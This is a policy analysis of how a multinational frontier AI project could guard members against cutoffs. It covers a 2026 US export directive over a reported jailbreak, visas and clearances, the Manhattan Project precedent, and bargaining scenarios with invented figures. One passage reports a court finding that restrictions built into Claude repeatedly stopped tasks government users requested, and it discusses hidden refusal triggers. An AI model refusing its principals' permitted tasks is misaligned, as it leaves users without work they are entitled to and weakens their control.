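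Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had warned senior officials. The fear was that users could use the underlying model's full abilities, including finding unknown security flaws and writing code to exploit them. The directive cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would gain these abilities.

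Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process. It also warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can rule out narrow jailbreaks.

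Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because Anthropic was judging its own product and the government gave no public technical explanation. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider the government's reason overstated. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had invited the directive by advertising how dangerous its models were. A joint project that published honest warnings about its model would give a host state a similar justification.

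On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. American organisations regained the model first, while NATO and ENISA apparently had to wait. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. An American operator might restrict a joint project's model after a similar request, without a formal order that other members could challenge.

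The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to it. The last condition lets Washington learn about foreign users, but only about conduct that Anthropic considers malicious. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

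### A new reading of export law

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

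Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these provisions this way. In the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, the department had claimed authority over model weights, but not over a model as such. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export if they did not receive the code or technology behind it. Although the military intelligence rules name particular countries, the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. But Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

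No court decided whether the department was right. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. Legion argued that the directive exceeded what export-control law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once access returned. A government could probably use the same method again and end the restriction before a judge ruled on its legality.

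Congress may give the department the authority it claimed. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to items that foreigners use over a network. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending when the June restrictions ended. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator McCormick's office acknowledged that existing law does not explicitly address remote access. Mayer Brown makes the same point, since Congress would hardly need the bill if the department already had this power. If the bill became law, members of an American-hosted project would lose one of their best arguments against another directive like the one in June.

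The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips left the question open. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the department's older advice but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule deleted the export-control category for model weights. Five months earlier, the department had claimed a broader power over access to models.

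### Customers and members

The Europeans who lost access to Mythos were customers of a private American company, with no votes, treaty or share in the model. Members of a joint project would have all three. Cutting them off would break an agreement among governments, which would harm the United States more than withdrawing a commercial service. The June case is therefore weak evidence that Washington would treat fellow members the same way.

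If an American company ran the project's servers, access to the model could be cut off quickly. The Commerce Department could send a letter ordering the cutoff directly to that company, without going through the project's board. The company would face penalties for disobeying and would probably comply the same evening.

Members might also be easier to cut off than Anthropic's customers were. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, the directive also cut American companies off from both models. A joint project would presumably have a separate account for each government, so an operator could disconnect Germany without affecting the other members. Commercial providers may soon be able to do something similar. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls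 to evaluate users' nationality. If providers had such controls, the next directive could spare Americans entirely, which would make it much easier for Washington to impose.

The June directive still had a downside for Washington. A French government advisory council said that the long-feared "kill switch" had materialised, and some European lawmakers called for more independence in AI, as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict. Most customers could switch to another model that evening, such as one of Anthropic's older ones, but NATO and ENISA probably had nothing equivalent for their security work.

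The partnership of middle-sized countries that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey favour would guarantee its members access to its own models. Because the partnership would have its own operator, the US government could not give direct orders to the company running the servers. But the guarantee would still depend on whichever member ran them. For example, if all inference took place in France, Sweden would depend on the French government instead of the US government.

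### The Pentagon's case against dependence

The US government has argued in court that depending on a developer who can influence a model is a security risk. It was defending the Pentagon's March 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports the Pentagon's concern that the company might "pull the plug at any time" because of its views on AI safety. Anthropic replied that it could not control its models once the military had deployed them.

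On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that restrictions Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks government users requested. There was also a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On that reasoning, a developer can be a risk even if it never touches the model after delivery, because its earlier choices still determine what the model will refuse to do.

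The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. In August, Anthropic won a parallel case in California over a related designation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim".

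Even if the ruling stands, it concerns American procurement law, and the majority left the president and the defence secretary largely free to weigh the risks. It would not give Japan or Germany any rights in a joint project, but it would give them a useful argument. If the Pentagon can reject an American company for its influence over a model, other governments can reasonably ask for protection from a model that an American company has trained under American law. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model could simply not buy it, an option that a member would not have once it had paid for its share of the project.

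Members would need some control over training as well as access to the finished model. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain military tasks, it would still refuse them when run on a German server. A member with its own copy could try to retrain it, but would first have to find the restrictions, and a hidden one might not show up until a crisis triggered it.

### Promises of access

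In an "assured access" agreement, a supplier's government promises not to cut off a foreign customer. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on AI sovereignty on 17 June 2026, while the directive was still in force. According to the resulting memo, such promises are unlikely to be enough, because many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The Stanford program argues that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. A country might get leverage from critical minerals, cheap electricity, valuable data or a large market, but it may be able to use that leverage only once before the providers find alternatives.

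Several founders in MacAskill's plan have leverage through chip production, but most of their embargoes would take effect too slowly to counter a sudden cutoff from the model. A government that wanted to keep the model to itself for three weeks, perhaps during a war, might accept the risk of an embargo.

A treaty could reduce this imbalance by making the government that orders a cutoff share the harm. Some suspensions will be justified, since models do have dangerous flaws, and a government that discovers one should be able to act before the board meets. The treaty could let any member order a suspension for safety reasons, provided the suspension applied to everyone, including that member's own ministries and armed forces, and ended after ten days unless the board renewed it. Something similar happened by accident in June, when Anthropic had to shut out Americans along with everyone else.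 The US government's first concession was to restore Mythos to American organisations. But equal treatment would restrain the United States less than other members, because it could use models from American companies instead. Congress would also have to exempt the project from export controls, and could repeal the exemption later.

### Reserved machines and local copies

Members could also reserve part of the project's inference capacity for themselves. This would protect them against losing their place in the queue during a crisis, but separate reserves would be expensive. Suppose nine members each normally need 10,000 H100-equivalents and 20,000 in a crisis, and no more than two have a crisis at once. A shared pool of 110,000 would be enough, while separate reserves would take 180,000, or 64% more. Members could save most of the difference by lending out their idle machines, if each could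 take its own back immediately.

The founders would also have to agree on the size of the reserves. If reserves were proportional to equity, and the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, each of the eight would get a little over 9,000 of the project's 500,000 H100-equivalents for inference. That might be too little for Germany and more than New Zealand could use.

In a dispute with the United States, the location of the reserve would matter more than its size. A reserve in Texas would protect Japan against heavy American demand, but not against an order to the operator. A reserve in Japan with a Japanese operator would protect against both, if the complete model were already running there. The project could still withhold newer versions, so this protection would weaken with each new release.

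A full local copy of the model gives a member the most independence. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would be just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model. Running it takes additional memory, so four machines with eight chips each would be a more realistic minimum. Serving a whole government would take far more, but a small installation could keep the most urgent work going. It would also keep the member's requests out of everyone else's logs, so the other members couldn't see whether that member was using the model for cyberattacks. They would also have one more site to protect against theft.

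The Stanford memo distinguishes tasks that "good enough" AI can handle from those that need a frontier model. Members could, for example, use local copies of older models for hospitals and tax offices, and keep their reserved capacity on the newest model for tasks such as cyber defence. A cutoff would then affect fewer services, but they would be the ones that mattered most in a conflict.

### Learning from the answers

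A member without a copy of the project's model can prepare for a cutoff through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The member sends the project's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The operator cannot switch off this imitation, but it is usually weaker than the original because the answers show only part of what the original can do. It also becomes outdated as the project releases better models.

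Rate limits could determine whether this is practical. A member that needs 10 million answers could collect them in a little over two days at 50 answers a second, but would need almost four months at one a second. The operator might also recognise the attempt in its logs and block the account.

American officials would probably be reluctant to allow distillation. Fried describes fear of Chinese companies distilling American models as one reason for restricting access. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) covers a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to help companies prevent such attacks. The project's treaty would need an explicit rule on whether members may distil the model. If it allowed this, members could build a modest fallback without holding the weights, but they would have to guard it, since a good imitation would also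 be worth stealing.

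## Visas, clearances and who may see the work

A member state's scientists need the host state's permission to work where the model is made, even if a treaty guarantees that member board votes and an account on the model. The host decides separately on three kinds of permission. A visa lets someone enter the country and take the job, a security clearance lets them see government secrets, and a deemed-export licence lets them see controlled technology. American law treats the release of such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. A researcher may need all three permissions, and being refused any one of them is enough to keep them out.

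### American visas and the $100,000 fee

Most foreign engineers enter the United States on an H-1B visa. The employer petitions US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), and a consular officer abroad then decides whether to issue the visa. International Business Times' *Federal Judge Strikes Down Trump's $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Requirement* puts the annual cap at 85,000, with a lottery because demand is always higher. Employers enter the lottery in March for jobs that start in October, so an engineer whom a project found in Germany in April could not start for 18 months, and only then if the project won the lottery. Universities are exempt from the cap, but a company hired to build AI would not be.

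Some foreign workers can avoid the lottery. Canadians and Australians have their own work visas, and the O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no cap. Famous researchers can usually get an O-1, but the younger engineers who keep a training run going often can't.

In September 2025 President Trump barred new H-1B workers abroad from entering unless their employer had paid $100,000. Hiring 200 such workers would cost $20 million in fees, a small sum for a project that spends billions. The exemptions matter more, because Homeland Security can exempt one person, one company or a whole industry if it finds the hiring to be in the national interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. It could therefore exempt an American AI company but charge the joint project. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain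 Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) bases the fee on the president's general power to restrict the entry of foreigners, which he could also use to keep people out even if their employer is willing to pay.

Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts set it aside on 8 June 2026, and on 24 July an appeals court declined to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A California judge has since also ruled against the fee (IANS, *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee*, 2026). Klasko Immigration Law Partners points out that the Massachusetts court struck down only the agencies' policy for collecting the fee and left the president's proclamation standing. Trump has extended the proclamation to September 2027, and Brown Immigration Law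 expects the appeal to continue into next year (*President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*, 2025). The challengers took ten months to stop the fee, a long time for a project trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

An employer can appeal if USCIS rejects its petition, and can then sue. If the consular officer refuses the visa, the employer and the applicant can do almost nothing, because American courts hardly ever review such refusals. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024.

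### Clearances and deemed exports

Ordinary AI companies don't require security clearances, but a joint project would if it handled government secrets, as it probably would under Belfield's design, in which American national security agencies run its security. To get a US clearance, an applicant needs an agency or contractor as a sponsor and fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance. In late 2024 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, although a foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorization that goes no higher than Secret. Most scientists from the other member countries would therefore depend on clearances from their own governments and on the US government's willingness to accept them.

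Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each application for a deemed-export licence covers one foreigner and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence, but none covers Chinese nationals in the same way. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners under these rules, so a green card usually removes the need for a licence.

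A model's answers can contain controlled technology even when the model itself is not controlled. Just Security gives the example of testing an unreleased model for knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks, which might release controlled information to the tester. A foreign researcher needs no licence today for most other work on a model.

Britain, another likely host, has no annual lottery for work visas. Foreign researchers in sensitive fields need an extra security certificate, but citizens of all the founding members in MacAskill's plan are exempt. British clearances do not always require citizenship, though officials normally expect five years' residence for the middle level and ten for the highest, which rules out most newcomers. Britain also has no general deemed-export rule, so a Dutch engineer in London can usually read controlled technical files without a licence, though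 her employer may need one to email them to Rotterdam.

| Permission | Who decides | Usual wait | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work visa | USCIS, then a consulate | Weeks, or up to 18 months with the lottery | The employer can appeal over the petition, but hardly ever over the visa |
| UK work visa | Home Office | About three weeks | Internal review for mistakes |
| US Top Secret clearance | Sponsoring agency | About eight months | Internal appeal; courts rarely examine the merits |
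| UK highest-level clearance | Sponsoring department | Several months | An appeals panel hears existing staff, but not recruits |
| US deemed-export licence | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy | Up to 90 days, not counting pauses | Appeal within Commerce |
| UK licence to send technology abroad | Department for Business and Trade | About a month | Appeal within the department |

### Two weeks without the model

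The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the deemed-export rule can suddenly extend from a few sensitive files to a company's main product. In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Anthropic understood this to cover its foreign employees, wherever they worked. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco who had helped build Mythos could no longer use it, though the order did not restrict her American colleagues.

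Suppose a joint project with 1,000 researchers in the United States, half of them foreign, received the same letter. It would have to file 500 applications, and the foreign researchers would have to stop working with the model while those applications were pending.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, removed the need for individual applications to give Anthropic's foreign staff access to Mythos 5. It said that the company no longer needed a licence to give the model to its "foreign national employees" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The letter did not cover Fable 5, which stayed off limits to foreign staff until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Foreign employees had therefore lost access to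 Mythos for 14 days and to Fable for 18.

The letter also went through fewer checks than a routine licence does. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications (S&P Global (2026)). In a joint project, an ally would normally look to those departments for a friendly official.

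The exclusion of foreign staff may have been deliberate. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. Still, the government restored access for Anthropic's staff before it did so for most of the company's customers, presumably because Anthropic could do little with its best model while many of its people were locked out.

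### The British in the Manhattan Project

Britain's part in building the atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a member whose scientists lose access. In 1941 British research was ahead of American research, and Britain was slow to take up an American offer to work jointly. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. In January 1943 they cut off most of the exchange of information, arguing that Britain had no use for information about plants it was not going to build during the war.

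Churchill and Roosevelt repaired the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country agreed to get the other's consent before using the bomb against a third country or passing on information about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and others worked on separating uranium in California and Tennessee. The United States decided which sites the British scientists could enter, and none of them worked at the plutonium plant at Hanford.

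The Quebec Agreement's main weakness was its secrecy. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue full cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt died the next spring and American officials could not find their copy of the 1944 agreement, which a clerk had apparently misfiled among naval papers. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Most of the legislators had never heard of the Quebec Agreement. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that the Act would not have existed if they had seen it.

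Britain kept the scientists it had sent to the wartime project. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos on the bomb's design and the effects of its blast, led the British weapons programme with several colleagues from the mission, and their first bomb resembled the one they had helped to design. But Britain lost access to American plants, materials and test results, and its engineers had to build plutonium reactors largely without the experience gained at Hanford. They tested a bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans. In 1948 Britain also gave up its veto over the bomb's use and let the United States have most of the available Congolese uranium, in return for a limited exchange of information.

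The United States restored full cooperation only in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law let it share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified at the time, and it needed the help much less than it had in 1946.

For a joint AI project, this history supports guaranteeing access in a published treaty that the host's legislature has approved. It also suggests that a country that loses access can fall back on its experienced people, but only slowly. Penney's team took more than five years to build a bomb after the government decided to make one, mostly because Britain had to construct the factories first. AI researchers sent home in 2027 could start sooner if their country already had a large cluster. Otherwise they would have to wait for one to be built,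 much as the British had to wait for their factories after 1946.

### Where the researchers are

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that roughly 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. The newest count Just Security gives comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank, and covers NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences. In that count, 38% of researchers took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and 72% of those China-educated researchers were working in the United States.

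These newer numbers are hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's count for 2022. In that count, 47% of the top fifth of researchers at NeurIPS had first degrees from China and 18% from the United States, while 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. If 72% of the China-educated group had worked in America, they would have been about four fifths of all the top researchers there, but MacroPolo put their share at 38%. The two counts probably cover different groups. In both, China is a very large source of the people who build American AI, and Chinese citizens are also the hardest people to get deemed-export licences for.

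The bridge powers' blueprint is more optimistic. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of the 87 leading researchers, out of 100, whom they link to countries other than the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people who had tagged themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025, and counted anyone who came from such a country or worked in one. An Indian at Google in California counts, and so does an American in Toronto. The other 13 come from the United States or China and also work in one of those two countries.

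The blueprint does not separate the two groups, and the difference is large. If 25 of the 100 worked outside the United States and China, the partnership would have to persuade the other 62 of the 87 to move. Some of those 62 may come from countries that are unlikely to be members, such as Russia or Iran.

MacroPolo's 2022 figures are a rough check. In that group, 35% had first degrees from outside the two countries and 30% worked outside them, so at most 65% could have met at least one of those conditions. The Google Scholar figure is probably higher because lifetime citations favour older researchers, and China's rise in the field is recent. China also blocks Google, so fewer people there are likely to keep a profile. The figure of 87 therefore describes the field's senior researchers better than the engineers who would build a frontier model.

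*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about the blueprint on the OECD's AI policy site, credits countries other than the United States and China with "a majority of the world's top researchers". That is true only if researchers who have moved abroad are counted under their home countries. The blueprint reasonably argues that money, large clusters and a cause they believe in could bring some of them back. A sudden American ban on foreign staff would probably bring back more.

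### Calling people home

Other members can also use reliance on foreign researchers as leverage against the host. Forethought's plan lists foreign talent among the reasons for the United States to join, because researchers from other countries may grow nervous about helping to build AGI that it alone would control. If the United States refused to join, their governments could threaten to ban them from working on American projects.

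The Soviet Union did something like this to China in 1960. After the two governments fell out, it withdrew about 1,400 specialists within weeks, and they took many of their plans with them. The withdrawal badly disrupted Chinese industry, but the nuclear programme, which had lost most of its Soviet help a year earlier, continued with Chinese scientists, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Democracies would find a recall harder to enforce. Germany could order home a civil servant on loan to the project, but an engineer with an American contract, a house in the US and a green card could ignore the order. The 2022 ban on Americans helping advanced Chinese chip plants worked largely because the engineers' employers were American. German researchers in California also mostly work for American companies, so Germany could not rely on their employers to enforce a recall.

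The small number of researchers from each country also limits the threat of a recall. Suppose the project has 1,000 researchers in the United States, including 25 from each of the eight other founders. A recall by one government would remove at most 2.5% of the staff, and a recall by all eight would remove at most 20%. The loss could do more damage if it fell on a small team, such as the people who maintain the training software. Even then, the United States could offer permanent residence to the best of the recalled researchers. A recall seems more useful as a joint protest at the start of a takeover than as a way to stop one.

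Shutting people out can also harm the host country. In 1950 the United States withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

### What the members could agree

The treaty could give the project's staff a legal right to enter. Employees of international organisations in the United States already have G-4 visas, which involve no lottery, but the AI company's engineers would not qualify unless the treaty covered contractors. The United States has had an agreement with the United Nations on access to its New York headquarters since 1947, yet it refused visas to Iran's chosen UN ambassador in 2014 and to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, in 2025. Treaty status would probably prevent ordinary delays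 and fees, but not refusals in the few cases the host cared most about.

Mutual recognition of clearances would save months of repeated checks. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as founders partly because they already share sensitive information. The other four founders would need more work. Japan, for example, only introduced a broad clearance system for company employees in 2025. Recognition also means relying on another country's judgement. The Americans accepted British assurances about the scientists Britain sent to Los Alamos, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union. His confession in 1950 ended talks on restoring nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

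Vetting most people less strictly would help. Just Security recommends matching the checks to the harm a person could do, with a simple check against sanctions and similar lists for most employees and the strictest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. If 50 of 1,000 staff were in that last group, a host using vetting as leverage could hold up far fewer people, although they would be the most important ones. A panel from several members should vet them. If Washington did the vetting for a joint project, it could exclude somebody without having to explain why. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies may assist AI companies.

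Remote work removes the need for a visa but not for the other two permissions. A researcher who logs in from Munich may still receive an export, and the June order barred foreigners wherever they were. An office in London that did all its work on machines in Texas would have lost access the same evening. Having teams in several countries protects the members only if each team has its own copy of the code, computers nearby and enough authority to continue alone. This arrangement costs more and makes theft easier, and people who work apart may learn less from one another.

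Rotation is cheaper, and Britain did something similar by accident. A member with 30 posts at the main site and two-year postings would bring home about 15 people a year who knew how the current system worked. It would also need about 15 new visas and clearances a year, which would give the host more chances to refuse. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting staff stay until the host had cleared their replacements. Rotation combined with a working team at home seems the most useful of these remedies, because it would still have some value after the host had broken its promises.

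### When AI does more of the research

As AI takes over more of the research, a project may need fewer people, and a host with plenty of domestic engineers would have less reason to worry about losing foreign ones. If a project that once needed 1,000 researchers needed only 100, the United States could probably find all of them at home, and the threat of a recall would be much weaker. Visas would also matter less, since a member could contribute useful work with a small team and many copies of the model.

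Permission to use the model would matter more. Just Security notes that the models companies use internally are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions. If researchers do most of their work through such a model, barring a foreign employee from it is almost the same as dismissing her, even if she is still employed and her visa is valid. The June order had this effect, although it didn't send anyone home.

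Returning staff might also bring home less knowledge than Penney did. He could take back a good part of what he knew about bombs because he and his colleagues had worked it out themselves. A researcher who has mainly supervised AI systems may understand the results without being able to repeat the work unaided. Much of the missing knowledge would be in code, experiment records and the model itself, so members that rotate staff through the project would also need regular copies of these.

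## When one member turns on the rest

Suppose the nine-member project that MacAskill proposes has been running for a few years, and the United States wants to decide alone when to deploy the project's models. The treaty requires six of the nine founders to agree, and the other eight refuse to change the rule. That evening, the US government orders the company running the American sites to disconnect all eight, bars their citizens from the work and stops licensing chips for their data centres.

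The project's size and all sums of money in this example are invented. The project has a million H100-equivalents, half in the United States and a sixteenth in each of the other eight countries, and plans to quadruple that number every year. The eight use 160,000 of them for everyday inference and have 200 researchers in the United States. Their own companies run the sites outside the United States. There are no off-switches because nobody has built the hardware for them yet.

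### If every member has the full weights

| What the eight have left | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Cut off from American servers, starting up on their own | Normal service | Normal service, but from an old model or a modest successor |
| Weights | A current copy | A copy one month old | A copy one year old, and anything they have trained since |
| Staff | 200 researchers locked out | About 100 back home | About 100 at work, the rest settled in America |
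| Compute | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000, when they had planned 560,000 | 500,000, when they had planned 2 million |
| New chips | Deliveries stop | None | None, unless they find another supplier |

The eight lose access within hours but can restore it within days if they have practised running the model themselves. Their 500,000 H100-equivalents easily cover the 160,000 they need for inference, and after a month a German ministry might hardly notice the difference.

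Most of the damage is to research. If the last training run took 60 days on a million H100-equivalents, the remaining 340,000 would need almost six months to repeat it. The eight could train about two such models in a year, neither larger than the one they already had. The US government could assign 3 million of the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents in the country to the same run and finish it in 20 days.

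### If the weights are split

Now suppose each founder has an encrypted copy of the weights and one share of the key, any six shares can decrypt the weights, and the model runs only at American sites. The eight founders besides the United States have more than enough shares to get the model back, but six of their governments have to act together. Since the model is already running in Texas, the United States can keep using it with only one share, as long as it leaves its machines on.

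Washington could therefore try to win over three of the eight. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), a plan for a frontier project without the United States, expects this kind of pressure, such as Washington offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join such a project. If those three took American offers here, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Germany would be one signature short. The American side would have only four shares, so neither side could decrypt the weights, but the Americans would still have a running model.

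| What the eight have left | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more sign | Encrypted weights, no running model | Normal service | The same as with full copies |
| Only five sign | Encrypted weights, no running model | No access | A replacement trained from scratch |

Staff and chip deliveries follow the same course as before. The five countries that held out would together have 312,500 H100-equivalents. Even using every chip, they would need 192 days to repeat the last training run.

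If every member had a full copy of the weights, the same three defections would leave the other five without the defectors' computers and staff, but they would lose little else. Splitting the key protects the members from one country taking the model, but it also makes each of them depend on the others staying in the project. A threshold of five signatures would have let the remaining five decrypt the weights, but it would also have let the United States do so with four partners instead of five.

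### A bargaining rule

The harm from a cutoff stops when the cutoff ends or when those cut off find a replacement, whichever comes first:

loss = harm per month × the shorter of the cutoff and the substitution time

A member's threat to cut off the others is credible if the member would lose less by carrying it out than it would gain from the concession it wants. Even a credible threat can fail, because the others will give in only if being cut off would hurt them more than conceding.

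Suppose losing access costs the eight $6 billion a month and conceding would cost them $12 billion. The concession is worth $10 billion to the United States, which is willing to maintain the cutoff for three months, losing $1 billion a month itself.

| Arrangement | Substitution time | Loss over three months | Do they give in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 3 days | $0.6 billion | No |
| Split key, six sign after two weeks | Half a month | $3 billion | No |
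| Split key, only five sign | More than 6 months | $18 billion | Yes |

The cutoff costs the United States $3 billion in every case, well below the $10 billion it hopes to gain, so the threat is always credible. It succeeds only when the members can't put the key together. (With only five countries resisting, their loss and the cost of conceding both shrink in the same proportion, so the answer does not change.)

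The value of the concession is the hardest number to estimate. A government that believed AGI was months away might accept almost any loss to gain sole control, and nearly every threat it made would then be credible. The other members could do little about that, but could still shorten their substitution time.

### When a smaller member retaliates

Suppose instead that a smaller member acts against the United States. South Korea could stop selling memory for American AI chips, or the Netherlands could stop ASML from servicing the lithography machines used to make those chips. No published estimate gives reliable timings for either, so the timings here are invented too. In the first case, memory stocks last two months, and then deliveries of new AI chips to the United States fall by 70%. In the second, the lithography machines run normally for three months without service, and then deliveries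 fall by half. In both cases, American compute starts at 12 million H100-equivalents and would have grown 2.6-fold in a year without the cutoff.

| What is withheld | US compute after a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean memory | No effect | No effect | 19 million, when it had planned 31 million |
| Dutch servicing | No effect | No effect | 23 million, when it had planned 31 million |

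Neither embargo affects America's access to the model or its copy of the weights, and America loses at most the 25 or so researchers that the embargoing country has there. After a year of the memory embargo, America still has about 60% more compute than it started with.

Suppose the United States cuts off access and South Korea stops its memory exports on the same day. The eight have no running model and lose $6 billion a month from the start. The embargo costs the United States $15 billion a month, but only from the third month. After two months, the eight have lost $12 billion, as much as conceding would cost them, so they would give in just as the embargo began to cost the United States money. For slow threats, the rule should therefore subtract the months before the harm begins from the shorter of the two times.

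Full local copies of the weights would change the result, because they would protect the eight and let them wait for South Korea's embargo to work. After two months and 20 days, the embargo would have cost the United States $10 billion, the full value of the concession.

South Korea might still decide against the embargo. If it cost South Korean companies $2 billion a month in lost sales, they would lose $5.3 billion in that time. The country's equal share of the $12 billion the eight were trying to save would be only $1.5 billion. The others would have to compensate it, and they should probably agree on how before any dispute, since the payments would be hard to negotiate during one.

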